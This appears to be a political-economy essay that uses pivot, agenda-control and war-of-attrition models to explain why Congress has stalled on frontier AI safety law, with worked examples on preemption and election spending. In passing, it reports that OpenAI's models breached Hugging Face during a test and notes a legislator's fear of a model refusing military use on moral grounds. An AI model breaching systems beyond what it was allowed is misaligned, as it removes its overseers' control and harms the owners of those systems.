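A single scale of strictness leaves out state laws. If the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois amount to 20 on the scale, the true status quo for the largest developers is 20 once all three are in force. That is inside the gridlock interval, where the override pivot and the president would not want stricter rules and the median senator would not want looser ones.

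Preemption also changes who votes for a federal bill. Suppose a Democratic senator has an ideal point of 60, her state has a law at 40, and she cares only about the rules that protect her own state. A federal bill at 30 with full preemption would lower those rules to 30, further from her ideal, so she would vote against it, even though she would have been a certain supporter on the single scale.

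A Republican with an ideal point of 10 might think a single national rulebook is worth 15 points. Having no law leaves him 10 points from his ideal. A federal bill at 30 with full preemption is 20 points away, but uniformity makes up for 15 of them, so he prefers the bill. With full preemption, he will accept rules up to 35. The Democrat needs rules above 40, so they can't reach a deal.

If her state's law were at 30, the two could agree on anything between 30 and 35. Stricter state laws raise the minimum she would accept in a federal bill, but they may also make him value uniformity more. If he came to think uniformity was worth 25 points, he would accept rules up to 45 and they could agree again. New state laws could therefore make a federal bargain either harder or easier to reach.

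California, New York and Illinois have six senators between them. If a weak bill with full preemption lost that many of the 56 Democrats who will sit in the next Senate, it would need ten Republicans to end debate instead of four. The objections to the June 2026 draft fit this account well, because they came mainly from people who wanted to protect state law.

Floor preemption would leave the Democrat's state law intact, so she could support a federal bill at 20. The Republican would accept it too, because it is no further from his ideal than having no rules. The dispute over the states therefore cannot by itself explain why Congress has not passed a mild federal minimum. Republicans at the pivots may want less regulation than this example assumes, or they may be refusing a minimum now because they hope to get full preemption later.

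Adding a second dimension also makes it less likely that the model has a single answer, such as 30. Tsebelis notes that with more than two dimensions there is practically never a policy that beats every alternative in both chambers. Several bargains might defeat the status quo, so whoever chooses which one comes to a vote has more influence.

### Leaders who keep bills off the floor

Krehbiel's model has no parties, and any legislator can offer an amendment. Magazinnik contrasts it with the account of political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, who hold that majority-party leaders control the agenda and keep bills from reaching the floor if they would divide the party or if most of its members dislike them.

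The worked example shows why a leader might do this even if he wants some rules himself. Suppose his ideal point is 10. If he brings up a bill at 10 and other members can amend it, they will raise it to 30, the strictest version that can pass. That is 20 away from his ideal, while having no law is only 10 away, so he does better by holding no vote. If he could forbid amendments, he would bring up the bill at 10 and it would pass. House leaders can often forbid amendments, so their failure to bring up even a mild bill suggests either that they preferred no law or that they thought the Senate would not pass one.

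In September 2026, ten House members appealed for immediate action on AI. That same week, Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled a day of votes, FedScoop reported, and the House left early for a recess that would run through the midterm elections. Nobody had to vote down a bill, because the Speaker did not schedule a vote on one.

Democratic leaders have done much the same. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) lists AI bills that failed despite bipartisan support while Chuck Schumer was majority leader, including safeguards for high-risk systems and rules on deceptive election material. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg put part of the blame on his closed forums, which left the press and the public with little understanding of the proposals. A bipartisan antitrust bill aimed at large technology companies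 also never got a Senate floor vote in 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026).

However, leaders also avoid votes they expect to lose. In September 1988, 53 senators voted to end debate on a minimum wage increase, seven short of the 60 needed, and Democratic leaders dropped the bill within days. Floor time is scarce, and *Revolving Gridlock* points out that the threat of a filibuster or veto can be enough to kill a bill, so leaders often don't hold even a vote to end debate. We would therefore expect to see no recorded votes whether a leader is blocking a popular bill or knows that a pivot would block it.

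Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which provides a rough test. If the new leaders bring up a frontier safety bill early and 60 senators vote to end debate, the old leaders were probably the obstacle in Congress. If the same bill gets only 54 votes, the obstacle was the senators needed to reach 60. The test is rough because the election changed the membership as well as the leadership.

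### Committees guarding their jurisdiction

AI affects defence, energy, labour, finance and communications, and Congress has a committee for each. Needing approval from several committees can be a serious obstacle to a bill, even if each is likely to approve its part. If each of the eight House committees that might have handled the June draft had a 90% chance of approving its part, independently of the others, the chance of all eight approving would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

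Several Democrats want a new committee to coordinate the Senate's work on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a bipartisan select committee on 9 September, and Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico did so on 24 September, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Luján wrote that the committee would "complement, not displace" existing committees. It would also hold hearings and recommend policy.

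The proposal became part of the contest to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had not endorsed a candidate, pressed both Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland to create a select committee. Van Hollen backed a joint committee with members from both chambers, but IBTimes UK reported that he would not give it the legislative duties of existing committees. On 1 December, Democrats re-elected Schumer, who had not taken a position on the idea.

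Committee leaders have been less enthusiastic about a select committee on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and that Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the committee on health and labour, did not endorse it. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

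Their resistance is understandable, but it has probably done little to delay frontier safety rules so far. The FRONTIER Act has been before a single House committee since July, so rivalry among eight committees can't explain its delay.

A select committee that could only advise would also do less than its supporters hope. It might build expertise and produce an agreed text, but the existing chairs would still decide whether to act on it. A committee with exclusive power over AI bills could replace several obstacles with one, but existing chairs have the most reason to oppose this version because it would take the most power from them.

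### The count in January 2027

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The 44 Republican senators can be ranked by how strict a law they would accept, from most strict to least. If all 56 Democrats support a bill, the fourth Republican in this ranking is the 60-vote pivot and the eleventh is the override pivot. Each Democrat who defects moves both pivots one place down the ranking.

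A similar count worked well in 2009, when Democrats had 58 Senate seats and needed 60 votes for President Obama's economic stimulus. Krehbiel's model implied that Obama should push the bill as far left as the pivotal senator would tolerate. Nyhan (2009) judged in *A gridlock model of the Senate stimulus vote* that this was almost exactly what happened. But Obama wanted the bill, so Democrats did not have to plan for a veto override.

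In 2027, the number of Republican votes a bill needs depends on whether Trump will sign it. If he will, four Republican senators are enough, and the House majority can pass it alone. If he vetoes it, an override requires eleven Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Democrats could therefore write a bill that Trump would accept, or one that would win enough Republicans to override his veto. If he opposed a bill that had only four Republican senators behind it, it would pass the Senate but his veto would stand.

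Some Republicans have shown interest. Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation into OpenAI after its models breached the company Hugging Face during a test. Even if both voted for the same bill, supporters would still be two short of the four Republican votes they need to end debate.

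### Guessing positions from party labels

Party labels are least reliable for the senators whose positions matter most, because the pivots are often the members who differ most from their party. Suppose the model gives every Democrat an ideal point of 60 and every Republican 0. The sixtieth senator would then be a Republican at 0, and no bill could pass, but that result comes entirely from the guessed positions. If four Republicans are really at 25, a bill as strict as 50 could get past a filibuster. Party labels can also make a bill look easier to pass than it is. If five Democrats are really at 5, they will reject a bill at 20, and it will need nine Republicans instead of four.

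Views on AI vary a lot within the parties. At a House roundtable in April 2026, described in AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race meant "engineering our own destruction". Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated manufacturing to Star Trek and asked how districts could attract AI firms. A third Republican, John McGuire of Virginia, feared that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force. A single label for all three would hide these differences, and McGuire's worry does not fit on a scale of how strict safety duties should be.

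Democrats also vary in their support for strict AI rules. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reported that members of the House Democratic commission on AI had received unusually large financial support from AI executives, investors and political groups. One of those groups, Leading the Future, endorsed the commission's co-chair Josh Gottheimer and spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. Donations don't show how a member will vote, but they are a reason not to count all 56 Democratic senators as certain supporters of a strict bill.

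Past votes are usually a better guide. Nyhan used a ranking of senators based on their voting records, which worked for a spending bill because spending divides liberals from conservatives. AI safety has not divided them as clearly, and an analyst can't use the Senate's one decisive vote on the subject, 99 to 1 against the moratorium, to rank the 99 senators who voted the same way. The analyst also can't infer from the lack of a law that the pivots are at 0, because that assumes what the model is supposed to test.

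A recorded vote on a mild bill with floor preemption would help a good deal. Senators who voted for it would at least show that they prefer some federal rules to none. Those who voted against it might be content with no federal rules, or might be holding out for full preemption. The bill's sponsors could find out which only by offering them full preemption and seeing whether they accepted it.

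## How the war-of-attrition model explains delay

A senator who would accept a mild federal minimum may still vote against it because he hopes for a better bill later. If senators on the other side reason the same way, Congress can go for years without a law even though both sides would prefer either side's bill to no law. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, in which each side loses by waiting but hopes the other will give in first. Krehbiel's model cannot explain this kind of delay, because its pivotal legislators vote for any bill they prefer to the status quo. A war-of-attrition model can, and it also lets an analyst work out how long the delay should last.

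### From animal contests to public debt

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to study contests between animals. Two animals want the same prize, such as a patch of food, and neither can have it until the other leaves. Both lose time while they wait. In Maynard Smith's version, as Nalebuff and Riley (1985) recount, the animals value the prize equally and each chooses at random when to leave. The choice is random because an animal that always stayed for ten minutes would lose to one that stayed for eleven.

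Suppose the prize is worth 4 and each animal loses 1 for every minute it stays. If each animal leaves at a rate of 25% a minute, its rival can expect to gain 4 × 0.25 = 1 by staying another minute, which equals what it loses by staying. On average, the contest then lasts two minutes and the animals together lose 4 by waiting, as much as the prize is worth.

*Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) applied the war-of-attrition model to public goods, which benefit everyone once somebody supplies them. If a dragon threatens a village, every knight wants it dead but would rather another knight took the risk, so they all wait. Each knight knows his own costs but has to guess the others'.

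*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) uses the same reasoning to explain why governments let large deficits run for years after it has become clear that taxes must rise or spending must fall. A stabilisation, in the paper, is the set of measures that finally stops the debt from growing. Alesina and Drazen were not convinced by the common explanation that governments act only when things get really bad. Everyone can see the trouble coming, so the countries that delay would have to be less rational than the others. They also doubted that outside shocks explain the timing, since many stabilisations come without any visible change in circumstances.

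### France from 1922 to 1926

Alesina and Drazen saw three patterns in past stabilisations that pointed to a war of attrition. The parties agreed that the deficit had to fall but disagreed about who should pay. By the time they acted, one side had usually gained an advantage over the other, and the weaker side often paid more. The plan that succeeded tended to resemble one that had already failed.

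France after the First World War shows all three. By the early 1920s it was clear that German reparations would not fix the French budget. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister, a centrist, proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives and Socialists both opposed him. The Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, while the Socialists wanted a tax on capital and a more progressive income tax. For the next eighteen months the parliament did nothing about the deficit. Inflation rose sharply, investors moved money abroad and speculators attacked the franc.

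A conservative tax bill passed in March 1924, but a coalition of the left won the election that spring and then kept arguing over the capital tax. Stabilisation came in 1926 under the prime minister Raymond Poincaré, once the right had consolidated its power. His programme, much like the one he had proposed in 1924, raised indirect taxes and the income tax on the lower middle class and cut tax rates for the richest. Britain also had a large deficit after the war, but the Conservatives dominated its politics and closed the deficit quickly, in ways that suited their voters.

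Congress's record on frontier AI partly fits the model, since the House sponsors largely agree on the duties and disagree about preempting state laws. But Poincaré's opponents eventually accepted roughly what they had refused two years earlier, whereas the sponsors of AI bills have kept rewriting the preemption clause. Their rewriting looks more like bargaining than holding out with fixed demands.

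### The model step by step

Alesina and Drazen assume a country with two groups. At the start, a shock cuts tax revenue and opens a deficit. Until the groups agree on new taxes, the government pays for a fraction γ of its spending with taxes that do extra damage to the economy and borrows the rest. The main example of such a tax is inflation, which acts as a tax when a government prints money to pay its bills.

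The debt b grows each year by (1 − γ)(rb + g), where r is the interest rate, g is spending other than interest, and γ is the share of total spending covered by taxes. Suppose the debt is 100, r is 5%, g is 5 and γ is one half. In the first year the government spends 10, including interest. It borrows 5 and raises 5 through damaging taxes. After ten years, interest on the new debt has raised its yearly spending to 12.8.

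In a stabilisation, ordinary taxes replace the damaging ones and cover all spending, so the debt stops growing. The group that concedes, called the loser, pays a fraction α of these taxes, where α is more than one half, and the winner pays the rest. If α is 0.7 and the loser concedes at the start, it pays 7 a year and the winner pays 3. If it concedes after ten years, it pays 9.0 and the winner pays 3.9. Both groups pay more because they waited, but the winner still pays far less than it would have paid by conceding on the first day.

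Until the two groups agree, each pays half of the damaging taxes and loses a further θ for every unit of tax. People whose savings hold their value during inflation, for example, have a low θ. Each group knows its own θ, but knows only how likely each possible value is for its rival. Alesina and Drazen suggest that θ could also stand for the resources a group spends before the agreement on lobbying to keep the burden off itself.

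Each group chooses a time T(θ) at which it will concede if the other has not. The higher its θ, the sooner it concedes. Alesina and Drazen look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither group could improve on alone, in which both groups follow the same rule:

[−f(θ)/F(θ) · 1/T′(θ)] · (2α − 1)/r = γ(θ + ½ − α)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The group's private loss for each unit of damaging tax |
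| F(θ) | Probability that the rival's loss is below θ |
| f(θ) | Probability density of the rival's loss at θ |
| T(θ) | Time at which a group with loss θ concedes |
| T′(θ) | Change in that time as θ rises (a negative number) |
| α | Share of the new taxes that the loser pays |
| r | Interest rate, which also discounts the future |
| γ | Fraction of spending that damaging taxes cover before agreement |

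The left side is the expected gain from waiting. The part in square brackets is the rate at which the rival concedes at that moment, given that it has held out so far. The minus sign makes this rate positive, because T′ is negative. If the rival concedes, the group pays 1 − α of the taxes instead of α, which saves it 2α − 1 every year from then on. Dividing by r gives the present value of these savings.

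The right side is the cost of waiting. An instant without agreement costs the group γ(θ + ½), made up of its private loss and its half of the damaging taxes. Meanwhile, it avoids paying α as the loser, but the debt grows, which adds the equivalent of (1 − γ)α to what it will pay if it concedes later. The sum is γ(θ + ½) − α + (1 − γ)α, or γ(θ + ½ − α). The size of the debt multiplies the gain and the cost equally, so it cancels out of the rule.

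Each group waits until the expected gain from waiting another instant falls to the cost. With the numbers above and a θ of 1, waiting costs 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 − 0.7) = 0.4, and a concession by the rival is worth 0.4/0.05 = 8. The group should therefore hold out as long as its rival is conceding at a rate above 0.4/8, or 5% a year.

The groups also learn as they wait. A group with the highest possible θ concedes immediately, and one with a slightly lower θ concedes a moment later. So the longer a rival holds out, the lower its θ must be, and the less likely it is to give in soon. Eventually the group with the higher θ concedes.

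Alesina and Drazen add a deadline, because the debt may grow until the loser could no longer afford its share. They assume that at the deadline the government threatens to close the deficit by very harmful means, both groups give in, and a coin toss decides which one loses. A group that would otherwise have conceded shortly before the deadline does better to wait for the coin toss, so a deadline can make the last stretch of waiting longer.

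### What makes the delay longer or shorter

Alesina and Drazen prove several propositions about the expected date of a stabilisation. In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) later used the model to guide a study of many countries.

The groups settle sooner if damaging taxes hurt more, and later if something makes the status quo easier to live with. Wages that rise automatically with prices, for example, protect people from inflation and so tend to postpone the reform that would end it. A voluntary safety agreement might delay an AI law in the same way if it reassured legislators who would otherwise have conceded.

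Covering more of a government's spending with damaging taxes also leads to an earlier settlement. This is surprising because the government then borrows less, so its debt grows more slowly. But the debt affects the gain from winning and the harm from waiting in the same proportion, so slower growth doesn't change the balance between them, while the extra damage from taxes makes waiting more harmful. The result could reverse if the damage rose faster than the taxes.

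More uneven shares make the delay longer. If α is one half, winning brings no advantage and the groups settle at once. In the example where θ is 1, lowering α from 0.7 to 0.6 halves the value of the rival's concession and slightly raises the cost of waiting. The group would then hold out only while its rival was conceding at a rate above 11% a year, rather than above 5%. Alesina and Drazen interpret α as a measure of political polarisation. For AI rules, the closest equivalent is how much one side's version of preemption hurts the other. If both sides disliked a version equally, they would have little reason to wait.

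Greater income inequality can lengthen or shorten the delay. Suppose richer groups suffer less from inflation and neither group knows how rich the other is. A wider spread of incomes then makes each group think it more likely that its rival is poor and will give in early, so both hold out longer. Alesina and Drazen prove this for a spread that leaves the poorer group's expected income unchanged. But if greater inequality makes it obvious which group is poorer, that group concedes immediately. The poorer group loses in both cases.

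Alesina and Drazen think delay requires both differences between groups and uncertainty about those differences. A single group would know it was going to pay in the end, so it would pay at once and avoid the losses from waiting. Two groups that lose different amounts by waiting would also settle at once if everyone knew which group lost more, because that group could not hope to outlast the other.

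The argument is slightly too strong, because Maynard Smith's animals are identical and have no private information, yet they still wait, since they leave at random times. Myatt (2005) notes in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* that random waiting is also possible when the two sides differ in strength and both know it, but the stronger side then tends to quit sooner, which is hard to believe. Private costs are a more plausible reason for delay in a legislature, since each bloc can reasonably hope that its rival is weaker than it appears.

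### A worked example with two blocs

The timing is easier to see in a version of the model without debt or discounting. Suppose two blocs in Congress both want a frontier AI law, but one wants full preemption and the other wants floor preemption. The law will follow the terms of whichever bloc holds out longer. Each bloc's stake, G, is 4, meaning that a law on its own terms is worth 4 more to it than a law on the other bloc's terms.

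Each year without a law leaves a bloc worse off, by an amount c, than a year under the other side's law would. A bloc's c is equally likely to be any value between 1 and 3, and only that bloc knows it. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

Blocs with the highest costs concede first. Once every bloc with a cost above c would have conceded, a rival that is still waiting must have a cost between 1 and c. Over a short period, the cost at which blocs concede falls by some small amount d. The chance that the rival concedes in that period is d/(c − 1), so the expected gain from waiting through it is G × d/(c − 1). For a bloc with cost c to be indifferent, this must equal c times the length of the period. The period therefore lasts G × d/[c(c − 1)], and adding up all such periods from 3 down to c gives the concession time:

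T(c) = G · ln[2c / (3(c − 1))]

| Yearly cost of waiting | Concedes after (years) | Rate at which the rival is then conceding (per year) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 2.0 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 2.77 | 0.38 |
| 1.2 | 5.55 | 0.30 |

The bloc with a cost of 2 per year concedes after 1.15 years. At that point, waiting another month would cost it 2/12, or about 0.17. Its rival has about a 4.2% chance of conceding in that month, which would gain the bloc 4, so the expected gain from waiting is also about 0.17. The rival's chance of conceding falls over time, so waiting was worthwhile before this point but would not be after it.

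If the rival's cost is 1.5, the stall ends after 1.15 years with a law on the rival's terms. By then the two blocs' combined cost of waiting is about 4.0, as much as the whole stake. The loser would have done better to concede on the first day, but it did not know then that its rival was tougher.

The average delay over all possible pairs of costs is G/4 × (2 − ln 3), or about 0.90 years. Half of all stalls end within about six months. About 29% last more than a year, 12% more than two years and 3% more than four.

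Doubling the stake to 8 doubles every concession time, so the expected delay rises from 0.90 to 1.80 years. Doubling all the costs instead, so that they range from 2 to 6, halves the expected delay to 0.45 years. Doubling both leaves the delay unchanged, because it depends only on the ratio of the stake to the costs. A long stall can therefore mean that the sides care a lot about the disputed terms, or only that waiting does them little harm.

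In the same example, an expected delay of four years would require a stake of about 17.8, nearly nine times what a bloc with a cost of 2 loses in a year. If legislators thought the choice between full and floor preemption was worth much less than that, a war of attrition like this one would probably have ended by now. The example assumes the legislators' costs. Measuring them is harder and depends on who actually loses from the absence of a law.

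### Blocs that never concede

Some blocs prefer the status quo to conceding. In Alesina and Drazen's model, each unit of damaging tax costs a group θ + ½, and the group that concedes pays a share α of the new taxes. If θ + ½ is less than α, the group never concedes, because waiting costs it less. For example, if α is 0.7 and a group's θ is 0.1, it loses 0.6 per unit of tax by waiting and would lose 0.7 by conceding. For most of their results, Alesina and Drazen assume that no such group exists. When they relax the assumption, two such groups never settle, and the deficit ends only if the government steps in.

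They think France in the 1930s may have been such a case. Deficits had returned with the Depression, but without the high inflation of the 1920s, so perhaps neither side suffered enough to give in. The parties had not resolved the dispute when the Second World War broke out.

Legislators who want no federal safety law are in the same position, and so are those who prefer California's law to a weaker federal one, at least while full preemption is the only offer. Suppose each bloc has a 30% chance of being of this kind, independently of the other. Then:

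- in 49% of cases both blocs would concede eventually, and the war of attrition runs its course;
- in 42% exactly one bloc would never concede, so it gets the law on its own terms;
- in 9% neither would ever concede, and the stall is permanent.

The 9% figure assumes that each bloc's willingness to wait is independent of the other's. If the same circumstances, such as a long period without accidents, made both blocs content to wait, the chance of a permanent stall could be as high as 30%.

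The possibility of a stubborn rival also makes ordinary blocs concede sooner. In the two-bloc example, an ordinary bloc with a cost of 2 concedes after 0.71 years instead of 1.15. By then, the chance that its rival will never concede has risen from 30% to 46%, because many ordinary rivals would already have conceded. Even an ordinary bloc with the lowest cost concedes within 2.95 years, so with these numbers a stall that lasts three years will never end.

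The two versions of the example differ on what would end a long stall. If every bloc will concede after waiting long enough, the stall will end eventually, and it will end sooner if waiting becomes worse for the blocs. If both blocs prefer the status quo to conceding, making the status quo slightly worse for them won't end the stall. It has to become bad enough that one bloc prefers the other's law to no law. Otherwise, the terms have to change or that bloc has to lose its power to block a bill.

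### When one side gives in at once

The delays so far were calculated by assuming that both blocs follow the same rule, but they may follow different ones. Suppose one bloc plans never to concede and the other plans to concede immediately. Neither can do better by changing its plan. The bloc that concedes would only waste time by resisting, and the other never has to carry out its threat. Alesina and Drazen acknowledge such equilibria but set them aside because their aim was to show that delay is possible. Nalebuff and Riley found that a war of attrition with private information generally has a continuum of equilibria in which the two sides behave differently. The stake and the range of costs are therefore not enough to predict whether there will be a stall or how long it will last.

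Myatt (2005) made slight changes to the game that leave it with only one equilibrium. In one version, each side has a tiny chance of being unable to quit. In another, there is a very distant time limit, after which a random draw awards the prize. In both versions, if one side looks weaker at the outset, as Myatt precisely defines it, that side almost always gives in immediately, even when it actually values the prize more. He concluded that the war of attrition cannot by itself explain delay.

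In the two-bloc example, suppose both blocs' ordinary costs still range from 1 to 3, but one bloc has a 30% chance of never conceding and the other only a 10% chance. In equilibrium, the second bloc concedes on the first day in about 49% of cases. It does so whenever its cost is above 1.91, even though its rival's cost might be as high as 3. The first bloc therefore benefits a lot from its reputation for stubbornness, whether or not that reputation is accurate.

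This objection is serious, but it weakens as uncertainty grows. In Myatt's model, the weaker side always quits immediately only if the chance that a side is unable to quit is extremely small. When that chance is larger, the weaker side gives in quickly but not always at once, and two sides that look nearly equal still fight. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, adds that a side generally looks stronger when others know less about it. Members of Congress know each other's public positions well but may know much less about what their colleagues would privately accept. If supporters of preemption were in a war of attrition when they tried again after the 99–1 vote, they evidently did not think the defeat had shown them to be the weaker side.

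Martinelli and Escorza (2007), in *When Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, kept Alesina and Drazen's setting but let one group be more exposed to inflation than the other. Katayama (2008), in *Delay in Fiscal Reform*, summarises their simulations. When inflation became more harmful to the exposed group, that group was more likely to give in at the start. When the terms of the settlement became more unequal, immediate agreement became more likely, but the expected delay also grew. This can happen because the exposed group gives up at once if its losses from inflation turn out to be high, while groups that do fight have more to win and so fight for longer.

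### Terms that the sides can negotiate

Alesina and Drazen take the loser's share α as given. The groups in their model can accept that share or wait, but they can't negotiate a different one, such as 60% instead of 70%. Legislators routinely negotiate terms, as with the changing preemption clauses in Congress. A war of attrition over fixed terms therefore describes two sides that have stopped talking better than it describes two sponsors who are rewriting a bill.

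In *Bargaining over reform*, Hsieh (2000) lets the two parties bargain over their shares, and they can still delay. Higher losses from the status quo make delay less likely, as in Alesina and Drazen's model, but foreign aid that reduces the cost of the reform increases the delay. Katayama describes related work by Alessandra Casella and Barry Eichengreen on aid that lightens the burden of whichever group concedes first. Such aid can speed up a settlement if donors announce it early, but if they announce it late, the groups may hold out until the money is about to arrive. Sponsors who add grants to a stalled bill to win support may therefore not get a vote sooner.

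Hsieh's model has only a few rounds of bargaining, so it can't show how long a delay lasts. Katayama's version has no fixed end, each group knows only its own cost, and either can make offers. A group with high costs makes an offer early, while one with low costs delays its offer to prove that it can hold out. If costs are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and the groups can reply to each other almost instantly, the rival accepts the first offer at once when its cost is at least half the proposer's. Otherwise it waits and makes a counteroffer, which the first group accepts.

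Katayama then compared the expected delay with and without bargaining. Bargaining was quicker on average when the groups were patient, or when the fixed terms would have been very unequal. With the loser's share at 0.55, the groups usually settled faster by conceding, because they had little to fight over and making offers took time. Bargaining helped much more with the share at 0.79, and also when the groups had low costs and would otherwise have held out for a long time. If the fight over preemption is as uneven as opponents of preemption say, negotiation should shorten it, though in his model even sincere negotiators use delay to show they are tough.

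Bargaining can also turn into a war of attrition when legislators are unsure what voters want. *Bargaining under Almost Complete Information* (Basak, 2022) models two political leaders bargaining over a policy, where one who compromises against public sentiment may suffer for it in the next primary. If both leaders know which way the public leans, they immediately agree on terms that reflect it. If there is a small chance that they don't know, the only equilibrium resembles a war of attrition, even though the leaders can offer any compromise they like. Senators who could agree on a preemption clause in private may be in the same position if neither side is sure which version its primary voters would punish.

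## Who pays for waiting on AI rules, and who gains

The two-bloc example used invented numbers. To apply it to frontier AI, an analyst has to estimate each side's stake and how much it loses by waiting, which is how much worse a year without a law is for that side than a year under the other side's law. Some sides may turn out to gain by waiting.

Suppose a developer spends 10 a year complying with state laws. A federal law with full preemption would replace those laws with duties that cost 4 a year. A federal law with floor preemption would keep the state laws and add new duties that cost 2, for a total of 12. The developer's stake in which federal law passes is therefore 12 − 4 = 8 a year. Conceding to floor preemption would raise its yearly cost from 10 to 12, so it saves 2 for each year it waits.

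The table applies the same comparison to four actors. State governments have no vote in Congress, but their senators and representatives do.

| Actor | Loses each year without a federal law | Keeps by waiting | What conceding would mean | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Cost of meeting several states' laws | Freedom from federal audits and stop orders | Federal duties on top of state ones | Good on the duties, weak on their cost |
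| Supporters of preemption | Ground to each new state law | Freedom from federal duties | A federal minimum that states may exceed | Fair: their offers have grown |
| Safety advocates | Protection that federal duties might give | Strict state laws, and the chance of more | Federal duties that states may not exceed | Weak: nobody knows how much risk a law would remove |
| State governments | Money and time spent on federal lawsuits, and perhaps grants | Power to write their own rules | Loss of their frontier laws | Good: statutes, lawsuits and letters |

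### What state laws cost developers

Joshua Levine makes the economic case against state rules in *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that the projects firms never start are a larger loss than the cost of compliance, though they are hard to count. He gives no dollar figure for compliance.

Levine points to Europe as a warning and considers regulation a key cause of its lag behind the United States. The seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones, and in 2023 venture capital investment in start-ups was 165% greater in the United States than in the EU. However, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes the gap mainly to Europe's shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive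 immigration policy and rigid labour markets. The comparison cannot separate the effect of regulation from the effects of these other causes, and it is even less informative about what California's reporting rules cost a developer.

The number of state bills is also a poor measure. Levine reports that state legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, but governors signed fewer than 100. Many of the new laws ordered studies or dealt with deepfakes. He names only Colorado and Utah as the first states to regulate models themselves, and describes Utah's law as mostly a clarification of existing rules.

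For a frontier developer, the cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose a safety plan costs 5 to write and 1 to adapt for each additional state. Complying with three states' laws would then cost 7, and replacing them with one federal plan would save 2. If the laws differed so much that each needed a separate plan, complying would cost 15 and a single federal plan would save 10. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that Trahan's office proposed to "federalize" all three, so for now the saving is probably closer to the lower figure. Developers may instead fear future laws that are less alike.

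### What exposure to catastrophe costs

For safety advocates, the cost of waiting is the harm that a federal law would prevent. If a law would lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.8%, each year of delay costs $200 million on average. If it would lower the chance to 0.5%, the cost is $500 million. Nobody has the data to tell which figure is closer, because the disasters these bills target have not happened.

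A loss of this kind also puts little pressure on Congress. $200 million is about 60 cents per American. The political economist Mancur Olson argued that organised groups with a lot at stake usually prevail over a large public whose members each have little. Advocacy groups can speak for that public, but they bear only a tiny part of the expected harm themselves. Delay hurts them mostly by frustrating their aims.

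State laws further reduce what is lost by waiting for a federal law, because a federal law may add little to the duties that California already imposes on the largest developers. An advocate who expects states to keep tightening their rules could reasonably prefer no federal law to one that stopped them from doing so.

### What the two sides spent on elections

Two networks of political groups accounted for most of the 2026 election spending specifically about AI regulation. The main backers of Leading the Future are venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brad Carson, who had attacked the June draft's freeze on state laws, co-founded the rival network, Public First. The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the sums raised come from Scripps News'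 *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races then uncalled | 10 of 17 |

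The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The two networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million to help him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him, and he still lost. After that race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million.

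Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in the news article *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, report larger totals than the table, with $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz over the election cycle and $50 million from the Brockmans. These sums include gifts to Republican causes unrelated to AI, and they overlap with Leading the Future's income, so adding them to the table would count some money twice. The table omits what companies pay lobbyists to approach officials directly. Economists have done little research on this lobbying so far, and Agrawal, Gans and colleagues, in *Introduction*, list lobbying expenditures among the data the field still needs.

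In Alesina and Drazen's model, a group's cost of waiting can include the money it spends to avoid the burden. Here that money is probably too small to make anyone concede. The two networks together spent about $117 million. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI within three years, so the networks' total is at most about 1.2% of one such company's AI spending. Defending the status quo also takes less money than changing it because, as NDTV Profit points out, a federal bill is much easier to stop than to pass.

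### Whether preemption gets harder with time

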